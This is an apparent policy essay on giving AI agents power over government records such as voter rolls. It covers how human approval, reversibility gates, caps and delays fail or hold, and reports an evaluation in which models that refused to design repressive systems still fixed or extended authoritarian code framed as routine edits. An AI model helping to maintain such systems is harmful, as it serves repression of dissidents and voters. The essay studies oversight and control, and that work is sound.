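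In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on plainly authoritarian requests, such as designing a system of mass surveillance and repression. It used 138 scenarios at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%.

At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine changes to software whose code made its authoritarian purpose obvious. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 added logging to a program that gave worse answers to a company's critics. In one case Opus made the change but warned the user about the code. In another it refused to improve a program for targeting dissidents, which Hall calls very rare. AI models graded all the answers,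 and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the grades with human reviewers.

Hall found that the models that refused to design a repressive system helped maintain one when the request was small and technical. Editing code is still drafting until someone runs it, so the result shows that a refusal can fail to carry over to a related request even when the model can't execute anything. For a voter file, the corresponding risk is that a model declines to plan a purge but corrects the script that carries it out.

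Hall argues that the models seem unable to recognise what they are helping to build, even when their developers' published rules require them to. He doesn't conclude that models should judge the morality of every program they edit. The same request to improve a scoring system could come from a legitimate public agency or a repressive one, and he thinks democratic institutions should help decide what a model does with its suspicions.

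None of these studies combines a request to seize power with permission to change an official record, and none includes the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An election office could run that experiment on a copy of its system filled with invented voters. It would tell the agent to remove eligible voters from opposition districts, once in chat and once with the cancellation tool available, and count attempted and completed cancellations. It would also need to tell the agent to make some lawful removals, because otherwise an agent that never used the tool would get a perfect score.

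## Does a person between the draft and the action really check it?

If an agent proposes 300 wrongful cancellations of voter registrations and a registrar rejects them all, no voter loses a registration. Each of the three positions relies on someone like that registrar, whether to approve an action, read a document or settle a hard legal question. But if the registrar approves the whole queue without reading it, voters are no better protected than if the agent could cancel registrations itself.

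### What governments let agents do

An agent in a government office can recommend an action for an official to carry out, queue it to take effect once an official approves, or commit it without waiting for anyone. Recent official policies focus on the last of these.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* calls for a person to confirm any agent action that sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates a record, "unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible". Under this rule, an agent in an election office could queue a cancellation, but a person would have to confirm it before it took effect.

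The guide also recommends labelling each agent with what it may do, such as "draft only", and gives an invented example of how such a limit can fail. An agent meant only to draft replies to the public starts closing people's cases, because some reply and routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved. The label has to match what the agent's account can do.

Australia is more permissive and lets its agencies' AI agents commit some changes that nobody has approved. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government bodies, requires a human either "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person in the loop must approve an action before the agent takes it, while a person on the loop watches the agent act and can step in. The standard lists human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions among the measures for agencies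 to use.

Singapore's January 2026 framework, reproduced by compliancehub.wiki (2026), calls for human approval at important points such as irreversible actions, and for organisations to audit regularly whether that oversight still works. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the joint guidance from several cyber agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), also calls for keeping human approval for high-impact actions.

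US federal rules on "high-impact" AI are presumed to cover software used to decide whom to hire or dismiss, or to recommend disciplinary action. According to the Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, human oversight takes a use outside those rules only if the person reviews the case independently and that review provides the justification for the decision.

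Some of the tools agencies have named stop well short of the commit. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) describes two at the State Department: StateChat, a chatbot that one official estimates saves staff about two hours a week, and North Star, which monitors the media. Both supply information or text for staff to use. Maven, the US military's targeting system, also makes recommendations, but commanders can act on them within minutes. A pilot in Utah now lets software commit actions by issuing prescriptions.

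Officials disagree about whether a person should approve each action. On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that cuts to staff and contract support had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He wanted AI tools to do the work "and then report back to us". Under his conditions, agents would have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and would run without a person only if the agency had a good risk management framework and had analysed its networks and isolated them well. Staff would continuously monitor the networks and tools.

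Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared the situation to giving a child a gun, where the adult is still responsible for what happens. The other officials in Will's article discussed governance and monitoring without taking a side.

Rojas has identified a real problem, because requiring approval doesn't give staff the time to check each proposal. If an office can examine 100 proposals a day and its agent makes 1,000, then 900 have to wait or somebody has to approve them unread. But his conditions don't suit every job. An agent that cancels registrations needs permission to do so, so even with "minimal privileges" it could cancel one wrongly, and monitoring would find the mistake only afterward. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) describes a broader version of this mismatch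 in *Governing with agentic AI*, with agents developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

### Why people approve what they shouldn't

Doubts about human review are older than AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee software used in government decisions. He concluded that people are largely unable to do what those policies expect. The policies can then make matters worse by letting agencies defend faulty software by pointing to the person overseeing it. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt the software.

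One reason for his pessimism is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. People may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably. A registrar who can approve a match with one click, but has to phone a court before rejecting it, has the same reason to let a wrong match through.

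Approval fatigue has a different cause, which is the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a dangerous one is more likely to get through. Referring only the risky actions is hard. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

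Many people switch off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

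Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and found that users must often choose between two poor options. They can answer frequent prompts, or let another AI model review the actions with little explanation and little control over how it decides.

Some people who use agents also say they don't check requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. However, 76.6% said they checked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

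Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its requests. The users may be careless, or 93% of the requests may have deserved approval. To tell the difference, a researcher has to know in advance which requests are bad.

### How many bad requests get through

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed each of 80 volunteers 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

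The volunteers worked with one of four displays, 20 people to each.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
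| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the best display, people approved fewer than half as many bad requests as with the plainest one, but took about twice as long. Most of the gain came from giving them more information. The improvement from the third display to the fourth could be due to chance, since the plausible range for the difference includes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people using either of those two displays approved 7 out of 30 bad requests.

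A registrar's screen that showed only a name and the words "felony match" would resemble the first row. Any evidence that the match was wrong, such as a different middle name in the court file, would not be on the screen.

Half of the requests in this experiment were bad, so the volunteers had good reason to check carefully. People will probably check less carefully in an office where one proposal in a thousand is wrong. On the other hand, the volunteers were unpaid and had nothing at stake, while a registrar knows the work and may have to answer for a mistake.

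People can also approve too much after thinking about permissions in advance, as Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In this experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time.

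Another group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. When the agent then asked them about actions outside the task, they approved 66.8% of them.

Part of that gap comes from who received the question, because people who had chosen "never" for a category weren't asked about it. But that can't be the whole explanation. Even counting everything the "never" rules blocked, 60.4% of the actions outside the task went ahead in this group, and people had personally approved 133 of those 148 actions. They also felt as much in control as the other participants did. (Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

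Some of the approvals were reasonable. Nearly everybody let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task didn't call for it. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32.4% for people who decided on everything and 60.7% for people with standing rules. Users may approve such extras because the inbox and the money are their own, but a registrar can't make an unlawful cancellation lawful by approving it.

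In both experiments the reviewer acted as the agent's user, so the review protected users from their agent. Zhang and colleagues' finding that agents overstepped less often in runs where they asked the user a question also concerns protecting users from their agent. Voters may need protection from the user as well. If the official who wants a purge also approves the batch, the agent can remove voters from the rolls even when every approval prompt works as designed. Separation of duties prevents this only if the second person can see the evidence and safely refuse.

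Software can take over part of the reviewing. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that traces where each file came from and blocks actions that would break the user's instructions. With one agent, it cut the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed only slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The test cases were different, so these rates can't be compared directly with the volunteers' 24.2%. But the monitor isn't affected by fatigue, and blocking the violations a rule can recognise would leave people fewer requests to read.

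### A thousand targets in a day

Military targeting puts human review under more pressure than any election office does. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military, combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help identify targets. It makes recommendations to an officer, who decides. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that 20 people in one Army corps used it to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

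The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

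Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

These accounts can all be true. Suppose a target file described a school as a military building because the intelligence was years old. An officer could read every line, make the final decision personally and still approve the strike. More time with the file wouldn't have helped, because the officer needed newer intelligence. The remedy is to check the date of intelligence before anyone relies on it. But if people raised warnings and their superiors ignored them, the evidence was available and went unused, so somebody needs the power to stop the strike.

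The pace of the strikes has led to the suspicion that nobody could have looked properly. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds each, but that figure assumes a single reviewer who never slept. The average time that each reviewer could give a target is

t = (R × h × s) / (N × k)

where R is the number of reviewers, h the hours each of them works, s the share of those hours spent on review, N the number of targets, and k the number of people who must review each target.

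Suppose that reviewers work 12 hours, spend half of that time on review, and divide 1,000 targets so that one person examines each. A staff of 20 could give each target 7.2 minutes, and a staff of 2,000 could give each one 12 hours. Those times would halve if two people had to examine each target separately. The staff sizes come from the comparison with the Iraq war, not from the war in Iran, and review time can't be estimated from the number of strikes without the number of reviewers.

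Planners may have examined many of the targets in the months before the war, in which case the first day's pace is weak evidence of how carefully they looked. But an early review can be out of date by the time of the strike, because a building's use can change. An average pace also combines targets as different as a bunker that analysts had studied for weeks and a vehicle spotted that morning. Investigators would learn much more from a log showing who reviewed each target, when they did it, and the date of the images they used.

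Training may make reviewers better at checking. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, which they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task.

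Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of trials, so a sceptical reviewer can also block many good proposals.

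The comparison has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and nobody's life depended on the answers. The participants also had to commit to an answer before they received any advice. An officer who opens a finished target file, or a registrar who opens a list of matches, starts from the machine's answer, which probably makes it harder to disagree.

A more accurate system doesn't remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. They also point out that the fault may lie with the organization rather than the individual reviewer. If its procedures tell staff to trust a system more than it deserves, even careful people will make mistakes by following them.

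### From approval to sampling in Utah

Utah is phasing out human approval in one pilot as the number of patients grows. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, and lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that a physician checks a weekly sample.

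The software could write identical prescriptions for the 100th and 101st patients, but it drafts the 100th patient's and executes the 101st's. If the physician is ill that day, the 100th patient gets no prescription and the 101st gets one as usual. After the 500th patient, a physician may never look at a given prescription.

This is a sensible way to proceed for acne cream. The short list limits the harm, and the early reviews show how often physicians disagree with the software. But even if physicians objected to none of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of bad ones could be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). After 500 without an objection, the limit would be about 0.6%. Both figures assume that physicians catch every bad prescription they review. If they approve some out of habit, the true rate could be higher.

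Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, so the state may well extend the staged approach. That approach would work badly for the voter file. Patients can see that a cream isn't working and complain, but voters may not learn of a cancellation until they try to vote. Good performance on routine cases is also weak evidence of how an agent would handle an unlawful order. An agent could process 500 deaths correctly, by which point nobody would be approving its work under Utah's schedule, and then obey an instruction to remove the governor's opponents in the week before an election.

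### When a draft is already the action

An office should treat an agent's draft as the action itself whenever the next person to handle it is unlikely to change the outcome. OPM's test for hiring is a good starting point because it is based on where the reasons for a decision come from. For example, a registrar can explain why a voter is ineligible after looking at the court record. But if the registrar has read only the agent's summary, the agent has made the decision, because the registrar can say only that the agent thought the voter was ineligible.

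The same applies when a proposal takes effect unless somebody objects, as under Virginia's 21-day rule, or when the reviewer answers to the person who made the request and can't safely refuse it. If an official signs every order that arrives, an order on their desk is effectively no longer a draft, because it needs only a signature to bind people.

A heavy workload can weaken a person's check without anybody intending it. Virginia cancelled 119,322 registrations in the year to August, not counting the automated removals of January 2025. Spread evenly over 133 localities, that would be about 900 each, or three or four per working day, which leaves time to open a court file. If one state employee approved them all, that person would have nearly 480 a day, or about a minute for each. Even if the law still required a human to approve every cancellation, the agent would be much closer to carrying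 them out itself.

An office can measure how well its registrars catch errors by putting wrong matches for invented voters into a copy of the queue, mixed with ordinary ones, and counting how many of the wrong ones they reject. The audits in Singapore's framework could take this form. Offices could also follow the Government of Canada's suggestion to have experts do the task by hand from time to time and compare the results.

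Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 cancellations and 20 of them are wrong. If registrars missed errors as often as the volunteers with the plainest display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 11 eligible voters would lose their registrations, compared with about five at the error rate for the best display. If registrars caught all 20 in repeated tests, their office could reasonably treat the agent's list as a draft and put its strongest checks on the approval. If they missed half, the office should apply the same permission rules, testing and logging as it would to an agent that can change the voter file by itself.

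## Which changes to state records can be undone in time?

Several governments reserve human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, so their offices must decide in advance which actions those are. Most database changes look easy to reverse. A clerk can restore a cancelled voter registration in seconds if the system has kept the old record.

Restoring the data may be the easiest part of undoing the mistake. The voter's legal status also has to be restored, and the date it takes effect can matter. If the reinstatement counts only from the day the registrar makes it, officials may still reject a provisional ballot that the voter cast the day before. Some effects of the error may be permanent. For example, a voter who went home without voting can't vote after the polls close.

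Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, call an agent's action exactly restorable only if it meets three conditions. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever the agent acts for must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed version or acted on it. A cancelled voter registration can meet all three conditions at noon and fail the last by one o'clock if a poll worker turns the voter away in between.

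Restoring data can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file and another user then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both changes. A method that compared the saved copy with both later versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The test used only four small files, but an election office could make the same mistake. If it loaded last week's backup of the voter file to recover wrongly removed voters, it would lose everyone who had registered since.

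### Eight weeks in the death file

In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration recorded thousands of living immigrants as dead. The released emails and letters don't mention an AI agent, but the case shows how much can happen before an agency corrects a false entry.

The Social Security Administration issues the numbers that people need to work legally in the United States and to use many banks. It also keeps the Death Master File, a list of number-holders who have died. On the evening of April 7, the Department of Homeland Security sent two memos from its secretary, Kristi Noem, for the agency's acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, according to emails the agency released (Social Security Administration, 2025).

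Dudek accepted the request about an hour later. In his reply, which the Social Security Administration (2025) released separately, he cited the president's declaration of an emergency at the southern border. He wrote that the declaration obliged the agency to take appropriate action, consistent with law, as Homeland Security directed. He also wrote that the Social Security Act gave the commissioner broad authority over evidence and eligibility but did not specify how to take a number away from someone. He therefore ordered staff to rename the death file the "Ineligible Master File" and to include people whom law enforcement called ineligible for benefits, and wrote that their "financial lives" would be "terminated".

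Homeland Security sent the list at 9:05 the next morning. Its email described the people listed as immigrants on parole (temporary permission to stay in the country) who were on the terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records. It said the government had ended their parole that day and notified each of them in writing. Officials gave the Associated Press a further reason, that losing their Social Security numbers would cut the immigrants off from many financial services and encourage them to "self-deport" (Weissert and Hussein, 2025, *Social Security is classifying more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead*).

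Press reports said about 6,300 people were affected, and the agency later told its inspector general that the number was 6,231. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) said they included children and older people. According to Weissert and Hussein, the change effectively stopped them from working or receiving benefits and made it much harder for them to use a bank. Brookings' *Immigrants and the Social Security death master file* lists frozen bank accounts, declined credit cards and the loss of Medicare among the possible consequences of a death entry.

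Some people got their records corrected by proving that they were alive. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* cites a *Washington Post* report of April 18 that nearly three dozen had been reinstated after going to a Social Security office. That number mainly reflects how many people came forward. The agency could correct records much faster when it chose to, and in early June it updated all 6,231.

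The agency's new commissioner, Bisignano (2025), confirmed in a letter that its main file no longer listed these people as dead and that they were therefore no longer in the Death Master File. By then they had been listed there for about eight weeks, a combined total of roughly 350,000 days.

Correcting the death records didn't put these people back where they had been in March, because a separate decision had ended their parole. A letter of August 18 from the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) also reports that SSA added a "special indicator" to their records on June 23. The indicator marks a Social Security number that SSA may have issued properly to someone who no longer has current immigration status. If these people contacted SSA, staff were to refer them to a Homeland Security app.

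Warren, Wyden, Durbin and other senators (2025) argued that the new flag could do much the same damage as the death entry. An employer or bank that checks a flagged number learns only that the details don't match, so neither it nor the person who holds the number knows what to correct. The senators knew of no notice to the people affected or process for appeals.

The inspector general wrote that the audit office did not plan to examine the matter further. The letter mentions a new review of wrongly recorded deaths, but that review covers January 2020 to December 2024, which excludes these entries. In September, eight members of the U.S. Senate (2025) replied that the office had relied on the agency's own account, and that the harm could continue after the agency had stopped the practice. The inspector general's letter doesn't say how many people lost wages, missed payments or left the country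 during those eight weeks, or whether anyone would compensate them.

Someone who accepts the government's reasons can still object to the method. Officials can record that a person has lost permission to work without entering a false death that other organisations act on. Dudek's new name for the file might have made the entries technically true, but the agency later described them as additions to its "death records".

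Undoing a change also achieves little if the person who ordered it needed it to last only a short time. The officials hoped immigrants would leave the country, and correcting the record in June didn't bring back someone who had left in May because of a frozen bank account.

Jeremiah Schofield, a former Social Security official, has since alleged that Homeland Security sent a second list, of 2.7 million people. According to FedScoop's *Democrats push SSA on reported DOGE plan to ‘kill off’ living individuals*, Schofield says he heard a member of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, explain that the aim was for hardship to drive these people out of the country, or for them to seek help at a Social Security office, where staff would send them on to be detained. If that is accurate, asking for a correction would have been dangerous, and few people would have dared to do it.

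The agency says it did not add the 2.7 million names, and Schofield knew of no such entries when he left in October 2025. FedScoop's *SSA hasn’t marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026) reports that Bisignano told Congress the agency has added no living people to the file since he arrived.

### The same mistake, a month or five days before a vote

The harm from a false death entry grows day by day, while most of the harm from a wrongful voter removal depends on whether it is corrected before the election. In an invented example, an agent wrongly removes 4,000 people from a voter file. Staff take two days to notice and can then restore 500 people a day, so everyone is back on the file by the tenth day. If the removal happens a month before the election, everyone is restored in time. If it happens five days before, staff have only three days to restore people, so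 2,500 are still missing from the file on election day.

In general, the number still missing at the deadline is

M = max(0, N − r × max(0, T − d))

where N is the number of people wrongly removed, r the number restored each day, T the days between the removal and the deadline, and d the days it takes to notice. The table keeps the 4,000 removals and the five days, and changes the other two figures.

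| Days to notice | Restored per day | Still missing on election day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 3,500 |
| 2 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 0 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even if an office noticed the error at once, at the original pace it would not correct 1,500 voters' records in time. The formula also somewhat understates the problem because it assumes everyone has the same deadline. Where early voting is allowed, a voter may go to the polls on the third day, before staff have corrected their record. Provisional ballots would help only some of these voters.

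The agent's tool calls could be identical in the two cases. Whether anyone can undo them in time depends on how soon people notice, how fast they can repair the damage, and when the deadline falls, none of which can be determined from the type of action.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on how agents can change course in the middle of a task, instead assigns each action a reversibility class according to its effect on the outside world. It treats the share of reversible actions in a task as knowable to a programmer before the task begins. That may be enough for an agent deciding whether it can back out of a plan. But the paper also counts an action as irreversible when compensating for it would cost too much, and the cost of restoring 4,000 voters depends on the date.

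Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem with a much smaller action, closing a browser tab. Whether it could be undone depended on the page and the browser. They typed text into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor didn't come back in any of the three browsers.

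In some cases, the type of action is enough to tell whether it can be undone. An office can always treat sending private data to outsiders as irreversible, because nobody can make the recipients forget it. But it can't safely treat every cancellation as reversible just because a "reinstate" button exists.

Whether a change can be undone in time also depends on the size of the batch. In the voter example, with five days left, the office could restore 1,500 people in time but not 4,000. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents handle risk, rates the scale of an action separately from its reversibility. Separate ratings help a tester change one condition at a time, even though scale partly determines reversibility in the voter example.

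US election law already reflects this reasoning. The 90-day ban on systematic removals, the subject of Virginia's 2024 dispute, doesn't apply to the same removals earlier in the year. Florida tested the ban in 2012 by searching its rolls for noncitizens. According to a summary by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, an appeals court ruled in 2014 that a systematic purge shortly before an election is illegal, even if it targets only noncitizens, because there is little time to correct errors.

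### A gate that looks for a way back

An office could have software check for a way to undo each change before an agent makes it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a program that does this and described it in *POLAR*. When an agent proposes a call that would change something, the program works backwards through a set of rules to look for steps that would reverse the change. It blocks the call if it finds none that are good enough.

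People have to write the rules describing how each tool's effects can be undone. Each rule has a weight w, between 0 and 1, for its author's confidence, and the rule's type determines the score.

| What the rule says about the action | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | w |
| It can be reversed while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly makes up for it, at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
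| It uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

A sequence of steps gets the score of its weakest step, and Kang and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.80. A partial remedy with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes. With a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.76 and the gate blocks the call. Cancelling an airline booking has only a partial remedy, because booking again creates a new reservation rather than restoring the old one.

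Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using six models. The gate raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.351 to 0.462, and three other fairly weak models also improved. But on the shop's tasks, the score of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

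The gate blocked 1,745 calls, including 910 where it found no way to undo the action and 833 where the action had an effect outside the system. Many of the shop's blocked calls were returns and exchanges, which customers are often entitled to request. Kang and colleagues had no independent labels showing which blocked calls were harmful, so the count is a poor measure of how much harm the gate prevented.

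The search for a way to undo each change may not explain the gains, because a gate that refused every change might have done as well. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues kept only the rules for exact reversals. The airline had no such rules, so the gate blocked nearly every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full set of rules.

How well the gate protected a voter file would depend on its rules. Whoever wrote them would probably say that "reinstate registration" exactly reverses "cancel registration". With full confidence, that rule would give every cancellation a score of 1, whether the election was a month or a day away. But rules can include conditions, so the writer could instead say that a cancellation is reversible only while enough days remain to restore everyone removed so far. The gate would then need the election date,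 the running total of removals and a realistic repair rate. A person would have to think of this condition before software could apply it consistently.

Kang and colleagues let a language model draft rules for new tools, but a draft has no effect until a person approves it. They warn that the gate may approve a harmful call if the rule's author lists a way to undo it but forgets an effect that can't be undone. The version they tested never runs the undo steps to see whether they work.

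Undoing a change also requires the old data. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on one system, builds each tool in three parts. One saves whatever a reversal would need, another makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state. The software deletes the saved copy when the agent's session commits its work. That would be too early for a voter file, since voters may not discover that they were removed until election day.

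### Small changes that add up

A gate that checks each action separately can approve a long series of changes that nobody could undo together. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes this kind of harm as depending on a pattern over time, including what is repeated and how one action affects later decisions. The order of changes can also matter. An error in a voter's address does more damage if it comes before the voter's registration is cancelled, because the notice goes to the wrong house.

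Suppose the invented election office loses its 4,000 voters at 100 a day over 40 days. Staff could restore any one day's batch in a fifth of a working day, so each batch looks easy to reverse. A hundred removals may not look unusual, and nobody notices the problem until five days before the vote. Staff can then restore only 2,500 people in time, leaving 1,500 missing. Splitting the removal into small batches makes each batch safer to approve but delays discovery of the problem.

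The courts may soon face a legal version of this question. On September 25, 2026, the Supreme Court let election officials resume checking voters against SAVE, a federal system for verifying immigration status, while a lawsuit over it continues. Votebeat's *Why the Supreme Court’s latest pro-Trump ruling is unlikely to affect* (2026) reports that the 90-day ban still ruled out systematic removals before the November election, but that officials could check individual voters. Rivas (2026) asks what would happen if a state used a bulk search to flag thousands of voters and then removed each one separately (*In SAVE ruling, Supreme Court signals path to weaken key protection*). The Court said nobody had asked it to decide that.

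If such removals count as individual, an agent could make the ban nearly meaningless. Individual inquiries have been slow because a person had to carry out each one, but an agent could complete thousands in a day.

One safeguard is a cap on how much can change before someone checks it. The formula for missing voters gives a limit, because everyone removed can be restored in time only if N is no more than r × (T − d). With the invented figures, the office could remove up to 14,000 people if the vote were a month away, 1,500 if it were five days away, and nobody in the last two days. The cap has to apply to the running total of unchecked removals, since a daily limit would still allow a large purge spread over many days. A single cap should also cover every agent and account that can make removals, like the shared quota that Zhou and Zhang suggest.

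Software can keep that kind of history. The file-tracing monitor from Hossain and colleagues detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when evidence is missing, it reports "unknown" rather than treating the action as safe. But it checks only for breaches of the user's instructions, so somebody would have to set the total for a similar monitor on a voter file.

Caps are a problem when an agency has good reason to change many records. In October 2026 the Social Security Administration announced that it had added 17 million missing dates of death and updated citizenship information in about 25 million records (*Social Security Administration Corrects Nearly 15% of Active Social Security Numbers*, 2026). At 10,000 records a day, adding the deaths alone would have taken more than four and a half years. A cap therefore needs exceptions, and anyone planning to abuse the system would try to get one.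 An agency could make large exceptions safer by changing a small random sample of the records first and waiting for complaints before continuing.

A delay gives people time to find a mistake before it does any harm. *Cordon* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, holds back effects on the outside world until software has checked the whole set of changes. After releasing those effects, the system can only record them or try to compensate for them. If the invented office held each removal for three days and noticed the mistake after two, it could cancel the batch before any of the 4,000 voters lost their registration. Restorations shouldn't have to wait, because delaying them would only prolong the harm.

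A delay helps only if someone reviews the change during it. In the Social Security case, the memos, the approval and the list of names all arrived within 15 hours. Officials already knew whether the people on the list were dead, so a week's pause to check might have changed nothing without notice to someone outside the government.

Notifying the people affected makes a small batch of changes less likely to go unseen, because each letter describes one person's record and no one has to spot an unusual total. The letter has to name the right change. Homeland Security says the immigrants received written notice that their parole had ended, but that wouldn't tell them why a bank had rejected their Social Security number. A useful letter would state what the agency plans to record, its evidence and how to object, and the old record would stay in force while the agency considers an objection.

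Letters are least reliable for people who officials suspect have moved, since the only address on file may be the old one. An election office could also use any phone number or email address it has, and could treat a returned letter as a reason to check again before removing anyone from the rolls.

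## Do permission checks work when the person seeking power controls the permissions?

Permission checks can stop an agent that misreads its instructions or a clerk who exceeds their authority. But the person best placed to take power unlawfully may also decide what everyone's account can do. Caps on removals, waiting periods and rules about notices have the same weakness, because they protect people only while they stay in force, and the head of an agency can often have them lifted.

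### Three limits on one order

Technical permission is what an account's settings let an agent do. The instruction is what the principal has told the agent to do, which Li and Zhao call A. Legal authority is what the law lets the principal order. If T stands for the technical permission and L for the legal authority, an action is within all three limits when

auth(a) ⊆ T ∩ A ∩ L

Suppose the head of a US federal agency orders its AI agent to dismiss 300 career employees because of their politics. The agent's account can process dismissals, so the order is within T. The agency head has named all 300 people, so the order is also within A. But it is outside L, because federal law protects these employees from dismissal for their political views.

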